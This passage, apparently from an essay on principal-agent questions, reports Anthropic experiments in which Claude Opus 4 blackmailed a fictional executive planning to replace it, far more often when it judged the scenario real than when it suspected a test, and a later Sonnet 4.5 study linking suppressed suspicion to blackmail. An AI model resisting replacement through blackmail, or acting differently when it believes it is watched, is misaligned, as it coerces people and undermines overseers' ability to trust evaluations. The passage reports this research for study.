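Some experiments suggest that language models also behave differently when they think they are being watched. In 2025, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional office where it could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The model blackmailed him in about 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with fewer than 7 percent of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so something else might explain both the suspicion and the lower rate of blackmail. But in the later experiment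 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, blackmail appeared when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of suspicion, which also suggests that suspicion affects behavior.

The model had no contract, no wage and nothing else to gain from honest work in either experiment. The experiments are therefore evidence about whether a model's conduct in a test predicts its conduct elsewhere, but not about whether a principal who sees its effort can pay less for it.
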